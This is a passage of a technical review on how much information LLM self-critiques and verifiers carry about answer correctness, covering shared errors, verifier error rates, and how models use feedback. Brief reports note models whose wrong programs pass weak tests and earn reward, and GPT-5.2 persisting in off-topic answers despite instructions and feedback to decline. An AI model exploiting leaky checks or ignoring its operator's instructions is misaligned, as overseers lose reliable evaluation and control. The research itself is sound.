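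Verifiers can also differ in which error they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers (α) and rejected 16.2% of right ones (β) on mathematics problems. For AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised scoring model, α was 2.0% and β was 39.2%. The values of J are similar, at 0.50 and 0.59, but if half the answers were right, the language model would retain 20% of the information about correctness and AceMath 34%. If 95% were right, they would retain 15% and 20%. The test may understate AceMath's α, because it used artificially corrupted answers instead of mistakes that a model had made naturally.

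Changing the prompt can reverse the direction of a model's errors. When Naik and colleagues switched to a prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many more correct ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong proofs, fell by 27.3%. An error rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's verdicts with another.

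## Shared errors and the limits of checking without new evidence

Running a fallible evaluator again is an easy way to get more information from it. A second critique adds a lot if it makes mistakes on different answers than the first did, but nothing if it repeats the first one's mistakes exactly.

### Repeated critiques

Suppose a model critiques each answer twice and its errors are independent given correctness. Among the right answers, a mistake in the first critique then makes a mistake in the second no more likely, and the same holds among the wrong ones. Each verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is right by a fixed factor, so the logarithms of the odds add. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.15, an acceptance adds log₂(0.85/0.10) ≈ 3.09 to the log-odds, and a rejection subtracts log₂(0.90/0.15) ≈ 2.58. At a base rate of 0.40, the log-odds start at log₂(0.40/0.60) ≈ −0.58. For 1,000 answers,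 the results are:

| Two verdicts | Right answers | Wrong answers | Log-odds | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "correct" | 289 | 6 | 5.59 | 98.0% |
| One of each | 102 | 108 | −0.08 | 48.6% |
| Both "incorrect" | 9 | 486 | −5.75 | 1.8% |

The three rows leave 0.143, 0.999 and 0.131 bits of uncertainty. Their average, weighted by how often each row occurs, is 0.317 bits, so the two critiques together provide 0.971 − 0.317 = 0.654 bits. The retained fraction rises from 46% to 67%. A third independent critique would raise it to 80%, and enough of them would bring it arbitrarily close to 100%.

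Aksu proves the general rule and gives an example with a solver that is right 55% of the time. Each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four. An answer that passes five independent checks is right more than 99.9% of the time. But only a third of the right answers pass all five, and the solver has to keep producing new answers until one passes.

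Now suppose that the false positives are shared. The model accepts the same 10% of wrong answers every time and rejects the other 90% every time, but which right answers it rejects is a matter of fresh chance. If the user follows the majority of the verdicts, repetition gradually removes the false negatives and leaves the false positives untouched. In the limit α = 0.10 and β = 0, so

I(Q;σ) = h(0.46) − 0.60 × h(0.10) = 0.995 − 0.281 = 0.714 bits,

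or 74% of H(Q).

| Critiques in the majority vote | Retained, independent errors | Retained, shared false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 75% | 59% |
| 5 | 88% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 74% |

If the false negatives were shared too, every critique would return the same verdict and the figure would stay at 46%.

The 74% limit applies only to the majority verdict. In this example, a user with the full count of verdicts could do better, because the model rejects a right answer about 15% of the time but never rejects one of its favoured wrong answers. A long run of verdicts with no rejections would therefore suggest a wrong answer. This quirk of the example disappears if the model treats its favoured errors as it treats right answers. Suppose that some wrong answers look right to the model, which accepts 85% of everything that looks right and rejects everything else. For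 α to be 0.10, about 11.8% of the wrong answers must look right. Out of 100 answers, 47 then look right, of which 40 are right and 7 are wrong. No number of verdicts can separate the 7 from the 40, and the retained fraction cannot exceed 70%.

In this version, an answer that the model accepts has an 85% chance of being right, whether the model accepts it once or a thousand times. Someone who treated the verdicts as independent evidence would be over 99.99% sure of the answer after five acceptances. Repetition does help with right answers that the model rejected at first, which is why the retained fraction rises at all.

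Aksu gives the corresponding limit for any majority vote whose members share causes of error. As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the probability of circumstances in which each vote is more likely to be wrong than right. In the 74% example, those circumstances are the 6 wrong answers in every 100 that the model always accepts. If such circumstances never arise, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly than if the votes were independent. Aksu measures the slowdown by the spread of the vote share. By this measure, n votes with a correlation of γ between each pair are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)γ] independent votes, so a thousand votes with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

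Yang and colleagues include a similar correction for reviewers who check a program. If each reviewer errs at a rate ε, their idealised bound on the final error with m independent reviewers is ε^m, and with correlation ρ it becomes

ερ + ε^m(1 − ρ).

With ε = 0.10, three independent reviewers would lower the bound to 0.1%, but a correlation of 0.3 would keep it at 3.1%. Both figures are optimistic because they depend on one correct reviewer being enough even when the others are mistaken. When the researchers used three reviewers instead of one on a programming benchmark, accuracy rose only from 84.6% to 85.8%, with about 2.6 times as much generated text.

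### The ceiling on verdicts from the same evidence

These limits are cases of the data processing inequality, a standard theorem: processing evidence cannot increase the information it carries. Let Z be the evidence from which a model computes its verdicts, V. Once Z is fixed, the verdicts depend only on the computation and on chance, so they carry nothing further about correctness, and I(Q;V|Z) = 0. The information in V and Z together splits in two ways:

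I(Q;V,Z) = I(Q;Z) + I(Q;V|Z) = I(Q;V) + I(Q;Z|V).

The second term of the first split is zero, and the last term is never negative. Hence

I(Q;V) ≤ I(Q;Z),

whether V is one verdict or a million. In the second example above, Z is whether the answer looks right to the model, and I(Q;Z) is 0.684 bits, or 70% of H(Q).

Aksu concludes that no series of checks based on the same evidence can support a better decision than the best decision from the evidence itself. This limit holds however the checks' errors are related, as long as the verdicts depend on Q only through Z. Adding log-odds requires the much stronger assumption that the errors are independent given correctness. Putting a number on the limit requires calculating I(Q;Z).

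Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, applies the inequality to shared blind spots. Here Z marks the kinds of input on which a family of models tends to fail both when it answers and when it evaluates. The model assumes that, given Z and the answer G, the critiques jointly carry no further information about correctness. It follows that

I(Q;V₁,…,V_k|G) ≤ I(Q;Z|G)

for any number of critiques k. The word "jointly" matters. Two verdicts could each be no better than a coin toss and yet agree exactly when the answer is right, in which case the pair would settle the question.

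The result depends almost entirely on this assumption. An evaluator has the question and may be able to check the answer against it, which would provide information that does not pass through Z. Brilliant rules this out to describe one way an evaluator can fail, and does not argue that real models always fail that way. Brilliant also points out that anyone can define Z after the fact, broadly enough to make the assumption true. The ceiling may then be at its maximum, where it has no limiting effect.

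To derive a prediction from the theorem, researchers would have to fix Z in advance and show that it carries little information about correctness. Brilliant suggests using an existing list of 17 kinds of error, which other researchers compiled from the mistakes of 83 models. The list could not be used directly, because a label such as "computation error" applies only to wrong answers and so reveals Q. Researchers would first have to replace the labels with types of question on which such errors are common.

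### Shared errors in models that read medical images

*Verification Mirage* most directly measures whether a model's answers and critiques are wrong on the same questions. Its audit, called VeriMap, tests six open models that read both images and text and have up to about 8 billion parameters, using five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation.

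The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, so J could be at most 0.29 even if they never rejected a right one. They also rejected about 19% of their right answers, which lowers J to about 0.10. If 41% of answers were right, as in one part of the study, verdicts with these error rates would retain about 1% of the information. J varied across the six models, but the highest was only 0.18.

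A lenient evaluator accepts many wrong answers no matter which model wrote them, so these rates do not show that errors are shared. To test for shared errors, the researchers had each of the six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers the group had produced, without being told which model wrote them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. They then used a statistical model to adjust for how lenient each evaluator was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, an evaluator that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

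Models' general preference for their own answers, right or wrong, probably explains part of the effect but not all of it. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). Much of that average came from one of the six models, Gemma 4, at 26 points, and two models had a stronger preference for right answers.

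The model often repeated its mistake even when it could not see its first answer. When the researchers hid that answer and asked the question again, the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error in 79.0% of cases. Only about 8% of the new answers were right. Marking the relevant region of the image did not measurably improve J either.

The evidence from stronger models is less clear. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro were both poor at spotting their own faulty programs, and neither did better than the other when rating the other's programs. On DeepSeek's programs, DeepSeek's AUROC was 0.617 and MiMo's was 0.025 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. These errors seem to have been hard for both models to spot, so using a different evaluator did not help. Different models can also make the same mistakes. Brilliant cites Kim and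 colleagues, who found that when two models on a leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

*Verification Mirage* also fed the verdicts and explanations back to the answering model for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. In 87.7% of the initially wrong cases, the evaluator mistakenly accepted an answer at least once. That figure is weak evidence of shared errors, because independent errors could also produce it. If an evaluator had a 71% chance of accepting a wrong answer in each round, independently of the other rounds, it would accept almost every wrong answer at least once in five rounds.

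The researchers' fix, MirageCheck, rechecks accepted answers by looking for something in the image that could prove them wrong. The model first answers the question again without being shown its original answer. A second step, which is not given the image, turns the difference between the two answers into a narrow question, such as which side of the chest a shadow is on. A fresh call answers that question from the image without being given either earlier answer. A last call decides which earlier answer this observation supports, without being told which was the original. The original answer stays accepted only if the observation supports it.

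The procedure lowered the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.0% to 44.8% but raised the share of right answers rejected from about 19% to 36%. J roughly doubled, from 0.10 to 0.20, which raises the retained fraction from about 1% to 3% at a base rate of 41%. Over five rounds of revision, accuracy stayed at 41%, whereas it fell to 39% with ordinary verdicts. The procedure did not help on MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, where J stayed near 0.04.

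The narrow question seems to matter more than the fresh answer. On one dataset, J was 0.13 for ordinary verdicts, 0.16 when the researchers only withdrew every acceptance that a fresh answer contradicted, and 0.28 with the full procedure. Because the full procedure needs about nine model calls per answer, the researchers also tried a majority vote over nine ordinary critiques. The vote accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. This illustrates how little repetition adds when the errors are shared, though the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers ran the critiques at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same reply every time.

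### Can a critique add information at all?

MirageCheck used the same model, image and question as the first verdict, with no new evidence, yet its verdicts carried more information. This seems to conflict with a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from the data processing inequality, that self-critique cannot add information because nothing new enters the system.

The claim fails because the limit set by the inequality is too high to support it. Suppose someone asks for the prime factors of 8,051 and a model answers 83 and 97. The question and answer together (Z) determine whether the answer is correct (Q), so I(Q;Z) = H(Q), and the inequality allows a critique to retain up to 100% of that information. An unlimited reasoner would learn nothing from the critique, but only because it would already know whether the answer was correct once it had read it. Anyone who has not yet multiplied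 83 by 97 is still uncertain, and can find out by working it out on paper.

Shannon's measures ignore the cost of that multiplication. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that counts it. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules that a particular observer is able to use. Each rule f takes some evidence x, or no evidence, and returns probabilities for Q. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the set achieves:

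H_𝒱(Q|X) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of −log₂ f[x](Q).

The usable information is the reduction from having the evidence,

I_𝒱(X → Q) = H_𝒱(Q|∅) − H_𝒱(Q|X),

where ∅ means no evidence. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same Shannon information about the message's subject. A reader without that power can use only the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. A critique can also create usable information for a user who cannot check the answer alone, by turning a question and an answer into a verdict.

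The two measures give the same value for the verdict itself. Any user can assign one probability to "correct" and another to "incorrect", so all 0.446 bits in the running example are usable. That is how much information the verdict adds for someone with no other evidence about the answer, but it might add nothing for someone who could solve the problem unaided.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) emphasises that usable information depends on the observer in this way. In an individual case it can be negative, as when the example evaluator accepts a wrong answer.

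Under the theory, further computation can help but need not. *Verification Mirage* describes an experiment in which models often failed to use decisive evidence. Researchers asked five models to check a proposed answer to a question such as whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image. The models' verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts. When the researchers added the region's horizontal position, which settles the question, the figure rose only to 57%. When they added the vertical position, which was accurate but irrelevant, it was 44%.

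By contrast, Tsui, whom Brilliant cites, found that fourteen models failed on average to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they could correct the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. Adding "Wait" to the model's own text reduced these failures by 89.3%. Since "Wait" is not evidence about any answer, the models must already have had what they needed to find the mistakes. However, the experiment measured corrections, and a model can fail to correct an answer that it would have rejected if asked whether it was correct.

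More computation cannot supply a fact that a model lacks. The model can recheck its algebra, but it cannot work out who won an election held after its training ended.

### The gap between generating and verifying

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure experimentally how much models gain from checking their own answers. They call this gain the generation–verification gap. A model produces many answers to a question, scores each one, and keeps those with good scores. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. When the score is a yes-or-no verdict, the gap for one question is p(1 − p)J/q, the same as the verifier gain of Lu and colleagues.

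Song and colleagues calculate the gap within each question and then average over questions. This is a stricter test than comparing pooled error rates, because a model can't score well just by recognising which questions are easy.

The researchers took 128 answers per question from models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on two sets of mathematics problems. For the smallest models, and for Llama 2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every checking method, even though these models solved some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when asked to reason before giving a score. When the score was instead the probability of the single word "Correct", there was sometimes no gap, even in a model with 32 billion parameters. The models had the same evidence in both cases, so the difference fairly directly supports the idea that a limited reasoner can gain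 by computing more.

The gap was also larger in models that were better at evaluating answers, and smaller in those that were better at writing them. Most models gained nothing on tasks that required looking up facts or on reasoning problems beyond their ability. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had selected from their own output, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds and the answers became less varied. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, before training for long reasoning became common, so the size at which self-checking starts to work has probably changed. The disappearance of the gap is harder to dismiss as a result of the models' age, and it fits Lu and colleagues' explanation of why strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check.

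Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Future of Facts* (2026), propose that such gains come from what they call sharpening, in which a model uses its own judgment, without any outside information, to shift probability towards the answers it already rates most highly. The gain is possible because finding the answer a model rates highest can take far more computation than rating an answer it has been given.

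Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If it always chose its most probable answer, it would be right every time. But if it gave the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the same procedure would make it wrong every time. Sharpening a model toward its most probable answer can therefore bring out knowledge that ordinary sampling hides, but it also reinforces any error that the model gives more often than the right answer. An answering step and an evaluating step are most likely to share errors of this kind.

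### Evidence from outside the model

Running a program can supply both computation and new evidence. The program's output follows from its code and input, so a model could in principle trace it by hand, although the computer does this without slips. The expected outputs in a test can provide new evidence because the person who wrote them knew what the program was for, and the model may not have. If the model writes the tests itself, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the program.

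Complete tests settle whether a program is correct, but most tests are incomplete. A wrong program that passes a fixed set of tests will pass it every time, so repeated runs share the same error and add no evidence. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measures how often wrong programs pass the tests in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each. Of the programs by a small Qwen model that passed these tests, 15.3% failed an extended set of about 105 tests per task.

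This is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so α also depends on the base rate. If half the programs were correct and the tests never rejected a correct one, α would be 18%. The original tests would then provide 64% of the information about correctness, far more than most self-critiques measured so far but well short of the 100% that complete tests would provide.

The extended tests are sometimes wrong too. The study trained the model with the original tests as its reward, then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extended tests. Only 47.6% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because of some other fault, such as an extended test that rejected correct code or used an input the task did not allow. For two other small models, 45% and 63% of such programs were actually wrong.

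The false positives were concentrated in a minority of tasks. On 77 of the 250 training tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. A user who knew only the overall rate would trust a pass too much on the first group and too little on the second. Choosing among several programs does not solve the problem. In training, the model wrote eight programs at a time, and in about 12% of the batches with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive.

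Training with the weak tests did little harm to the model's performance on new tasks. After 400 training steps, it scored 0.2 percentage points lower than a copy trained with the extended tests, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. They used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs, so the result might differ for larger models or longer runs.

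Errors of this kind are easy to locate because they persist. Before any training, the researchers sampled 16 programs per task and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Ranking the tasks by this count closely matched where false positives later appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for just 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false positives.

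## What written feedback adds to a verdict

A critique usually contains more than a verdict. It may include a statement of doubt, the faulty line of code, or the formula the answer should have used. Yang and colleagues present their 46% as the information in "textual feedback", but they calculate it from the verdict alone.

Call the text T. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the whole critique provides into two parts:

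I(Q;σ,T) = I(Q;σ) + I(Q;T|σ).

The second term is the information the text adds about correctness for someone who already knows the verdict. The total cannot exceed H(Q), which is at most one bit. In the running example, the verdict supplies 0.446 of the 0.971 bits, so even a perfect explanation could add only 0.525 bits.

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) uses the same rule to show how much information is lost when a short label replaces a full report. The loss equals the second term, which is zero only if all the reports that share a label imply the same probabilities. A long critique may therefore add nothing to the label. For example, if a report consists of the truth and an unrelated coin toss, leaving out the coin toss loses no relevant information. Much of the text in a critique may be equally irrelevant.

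### Confidence that a yes-or-no verdict discards

Suppose the evaluator with α = 0.10 and β = 0.15 judges 300 answers, of which 120 are correct, and expresses doubts about some of those it accepts.

| | Answers | Right | Chance of being right | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without doubts | 80 | 76 | 95% | 0.286 |
| Accepted with doubts | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.934 |
| Rejected | 180 | 18 | 10% | 0.469 |

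A bare "correct" merges the first two groups. Of those 120 answers, 102 are right, which gives the familiar 85% and an entropy of 0.610 bits. Keeping the groups apart lowers the average entropy of an accepted answer to

(80/120) × 0.286 + (40/120) × 0.934 ≈ 0.502 bits.

The difference is 0.108 bits per accepted answer, or 0.043 bits averaged over all 300 answers. This raises the information the critique supplies from 0.446 to 0.489 bits, and the retained fraction from 46% to 50%.

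Suppose an evaluator accepts 120 answers, 18 of them wrong, and its written feedback expresses doubts about 40, including 14 of the wrong ones. The doubts add little information in bits, but they can be useful. A user who rechecks only the 40 doubted answers will find 14 of the 18 errors, while a user with only the verdicts would have to recheck most of the 120 to find that many. If the doubts were unrelated to correctness, they would add nothing, because the doubted answers and the rest would both be 85% right. Written doubts may also omit some of what a model could report, since probes of its activations can predict correctness better than its stated confidence does.

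### Information about the right answer

Whether an answer is right is a yes-or-no question, but identifying the right answer can take many more bits of information. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If all were equally likely, identifying the right one would take 9.97 bits. Learning for certain that one answer is wrong leaves 999 possibilities and supplies only 0.0014 bits. On a question with four equally likely options, ruling out one supplies 0.415 of the 2 bits needed.

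A critique that locates the mistake can supply far more information than a verdict. Suppose the reader knows that exactly one of a solution's 16 steps is wrong, and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. A critique that reliably identifies that step supplies log₂ 16 = 4 bits. None of this is information about whether the solution is correct, because the reader already knows it is wrong.

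If the named step is the faulty one only 70% of the time, and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the other 15, the remaining uncertainty about the location is

h(0.70) + 0.30 × log₂ 15 = 0.881 + 1.172 ≈ 2.05 bits.

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the critique named the right step, and the second is the uncertainty about which other step it could be if the critique was wrong. The critique supplies about 1.95 bits, slightly less than half of the 4. If it named no step in 30% of cases and was always right in the rest, it would supply 2.8 bits. As with verdicts, more information is lost when the critique is wrong without any sign of it than when it admits it doesn't know.

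### Finding the faulty step

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested whether models can locate errors in their own reasoning. In their method, Thought-ICS, a model reasons in steps, one per paragraph, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the answer fails a check, the model gets its steps back as a numbered list and names the first faulty one. A program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. The cycle can repeat up to ten times. The researchers used eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and six sets of questions on mathematics, science and common sense.

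The models also saw the same reasoning as unbroken text and had to quote the passage where the error began. The part the program kept was free of errors in 36% to 90% of cases with numbered steps, depending on the model, and in 17% to 67% with unbroken text. These rates are approximate because the researchers took the true location of each error from the judgments of three Claude models, which all agreed only 68% of the time.

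Most of the difference seems to come from how the models had to report the error. The program could not use 27% of the quotations, mostly because they did not match the text, but it could use over 99% of the step numbers. Where both methods gave a usable location, that location came after the first error in about 32% of cases with numbered steps and 35% without, across all eight models combined. The gap was slightly wider for models with at least 14 billion parameters (25% with numbered steps and 30% without), so numbering may also help larger models find the error.

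New attempts were 2.7 times as likely to succeed when the kept steps contained no error. Easier problems may explain part of this, since their errors are probably easier to find and fix. Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points when an oracle with access to the right answers selected which solutions to correct. But the oracle also stopped the process as soon as an answer was right, so repeated guessing could have produced some of the gain. The sampling baseline, a majority vote over ten answers, did not use the oracle.

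Without the oracle, the models had to check their own answers. They flagged 55% of their wrong first answers and accepted 89% of their right ones, so α = 0.45, β = 0.11 and J = 0.44. With about 51% of the answers right, these rates give a retained fraction of 17%. The fraction varied widely between models and was 53% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but 2% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The models accepted a smaller and smaller share of right answers as the rounds went on. Across all rounds, they flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of right ones. Samanta and colleagues describe the decline as a growing failure to recognise correct answers, but it could also arise because accepted answers leave the cycle. Suppose a model always rejects 8 of 100 right answers and has a 3% chance of rejecting each of the other 92. It would accept about 89 in the first round. If it then judged the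 remaining 11 again, it would accept only about 3, although its judgment had not changed. The real models rewrote their answers between rounds, but questions on which they tend to doubt right answers would still make up a growing share of those that remained.

The study also tested what the text adds by comparing two versions of the program. The basic version discards the model's written reasons after each check, while the other passes them to the steps that locate the error and write the new attempt. With the study's preferred checking method, keeping the text raised the gain in accuracy from 8.1 to 15.9 points for GPT-OSS-20B and from 12.0 to 22.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. For the six other models, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 2.2. The GPT-OSS models were also the most reliable at checking, so their written reasons were probably more accurate. They also had more to gain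 because the researchers had switched off the models' usual hidden reasoning for writing solutions.

### Training on critiques

Reinforcement learning often gives a model a single yes-or-no reward for each attempt. Such a reward carries at most one bit of information, and much less when success is rare. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B solved 0.1% of the puzzles in a test called Binary Matrix, so the reward for an attempt had an entropy of 0.011 bits.

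Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, added written critiques to Llama's training. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, criticised each failed attempt, and Llama tried again. The critiques were available only in training, so Llama had to learn to give better first answers. One method, self-distillation, trains Llama to produce its revised answers without seeing the critique, and the other trains it to predict the critique.

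| First-try score | Before training | Reward only | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains were large on puzzles and modest on mathematics, where they reached at most 8 points with a different training set. Showing Llama the critiques while training it on the reward was enough on only one of the three puzzles, Binary Matrix, where it scored 95.0%.

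Self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered as well as the chance to try again. But the critiques came from a model about 30 times the size of Llama, the learner, and may have contained knowledge that Llama lacked. The experiment therefore does not show that a model could learn as much from criticising itself.

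In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a model using hints from a teacher that can be the same model as the student. The teacher is given the reference solution and offers hints without revealing the answer. After training this way on mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash made better use of hints on three other kinds of task, and its average score rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning left it at 31.9%. When the student also learned to predict the teacher's critiques, it became better at correcting itself without a teacher or reference solution. Outside information used in training can thus improve a model's later self-critiques, even though those critiques draw on no new evidence.

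### Feedback that models receive but do not use

Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could learn from a critique, but a model that revises its answer may use much less. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this shortfall by giving models nearly ideal feedback. GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, and explained what was wrong with each failed attempt. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, had up to ten rounds to correct their answers.

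Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what a model would reach if it used all the feedback. The best models finished 15 to 25 points short of that level on the 2024 AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Another model, o4-mini, reviewed the problems Claude still had wrong and attributed 63% to 100% of the errors, depending on the task, to Claude's failure to apply clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. The 100% figures may rest on very few problems, since the AIME set has only 30. The category also does not distinguish ignoring a correction from being unable to carry it out.

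With detailed feedback, Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME problems, compared with 46.7% when it learned only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%. The larger gain on AIME fits the information calculation, although GPQA also left less room for improvement. The 85.9% is surprisingly low, because GPQA questions normally have four options, and a solver that never repeated a rejected option would need at most three retries to get every question right. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues saw models return to the same one or two options round after round.

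They found no link between this resistance and the models' confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already tried raised accuracy, but it stayed below the target.

Copying may be part of the cause. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) that had just made a faulty call to a software tool. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the faulty one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the models saw it fail. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of this increase. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase, but telling the models not to repeat the call did not help. Larger models may be less prone to this.

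Newer models still don't always use the feedback they get. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 842 revisions by various models, and it judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. In one case, GPT-5.2 had been instructed to advise on side jobs and decline other topics, but it answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. After feedback that it should decline, it kept its argument in every revision and changed only the side job it recommended. Revisions that addressed all the feedback often failed too, because they broke a requirement that the earlier answer had met.

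Five models also revised answers to specialist questions, each graded against a list of requirements. Yen and colleagues counted how many of the requirements that the first answer failed were met in the best later attempt:

| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent new attempts) | 36.5% |
| Only the verdict that it had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique written without the grading list | 36.8% |
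| A critique written with the grading list | 73.8% |

A written critique was no better than trying again unless the critic had information that the model lacked. The verdict alone can still help if the model can work out what went wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told only that its code had failed, the share of programming tasks it solved was 17 to 26 percentage points higher than with the same number of independent attempts. The difference was at most 3.3 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash.

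In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) paired thirteen open models as teachers and students, so that one model wrote the feedback and another used it. On olympiad mathematics, students averaged 43.9% after ten attempts without feedback, 48.6% with their own feedback and 60.5% with their best teacher's. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results. Across four kinds of task, differences between students explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, and differences between teachers explained at most 12%. These results suggest that the ability to use feedback often limits improvement more than the quality of the feedback does.

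Models resist feedback more in some settings than in others. *RefineBench* (2025), a test with 1,000 problems in 11 fields, found that most models gained little from five rounds of refining their own answers but improved significantly when told what to fix.

Models can also react too strongly to being told they are wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a chemistry model was always told that its answer was wrong, even when it was right. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. The message never varied, so it carried no information about correctness, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points after the first stage of training and by about 9 points after the last.

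## When the information improves answers

A verdict improves answers only if somebody acts on it. A developer can use verdicts to choose among several answers, decide which ones to revise, or train the model. The same number of bits of information can help with one of these uses and be useless for another.

### Bits that change no decision

Suppose 95% of a model's answers are right, and its critiques have α = 0.10 and β = 0.15. Each verdict provides 0.093 bits of information on average, but a rejected answer still has a 76% chance of being right, and an accepted one has a 99.4% chance. The best guess after either verdict is therefore that the answer is right. That guess is wrong 5% of the time, the same as without the critique. Believing every verdict would triple the error rate to about 15%.

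With these error rates, the critique's verdict changes the best guess about whether an answer is correct only when between about 10% and 86% of the model's answers are correct. Below that range, an answer is probably wrong even if the critique accepts it, and above it, an answer is probably right even if the critique rejects it.

The verdict can still matter if mistakes are very harmful. Suppose a user gains 1 unit from a right answer and loses L units by acting on a wrong one. An answer is worth using if its odds of being right exceed L. At a base rate of 0.95, those odds are 3.2 to 1 after a rejection and 161.5 to 1 after an acceptance, so the verdict affects the decision when L is between 3.2 and 161.5. If L = 10, the user gains an average of 0.45 units per answer by using every answer and 0.76 by using only the accepted ones. If L = 1, the best policy is to use every answer, so the verdict's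 0.093 bits of information provide no benefit.

Fano's inequality, which set a minimum error rate of 11.9% in the running example, follows from a simple argument. Suppose someone guesses Q from the verdict and is wrong with probability e. Anyone who knows the guess and whether it was wrong can work out Q. The uncertainty left after the verdict therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether the guess was wrong:

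H(Q|σ) ≤ h(e).

At a base rate of 0.40, believing every verdict gives an error rate of 12%, which is close to the theoretical minimum. At a base rate of 0.95, the verdict leaves 0.193 bits of uncertainty. This lowers the theoretical minimum from 5% to 3.0%, but the best achievable error rate is still 5%.

The bound is nearly exact in the first case because the two verdicts leave similar chances of a mistake, 15% and 10%. In the second case, the chances are 0.6% and 24%, so their average is a poor guide to what to do after either verdict. Yang and colleagues use bounds of this type to argue that better verifiers allow more accurate selection, but the bounds don't guarantee any improvement.

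### Choosing among several answers

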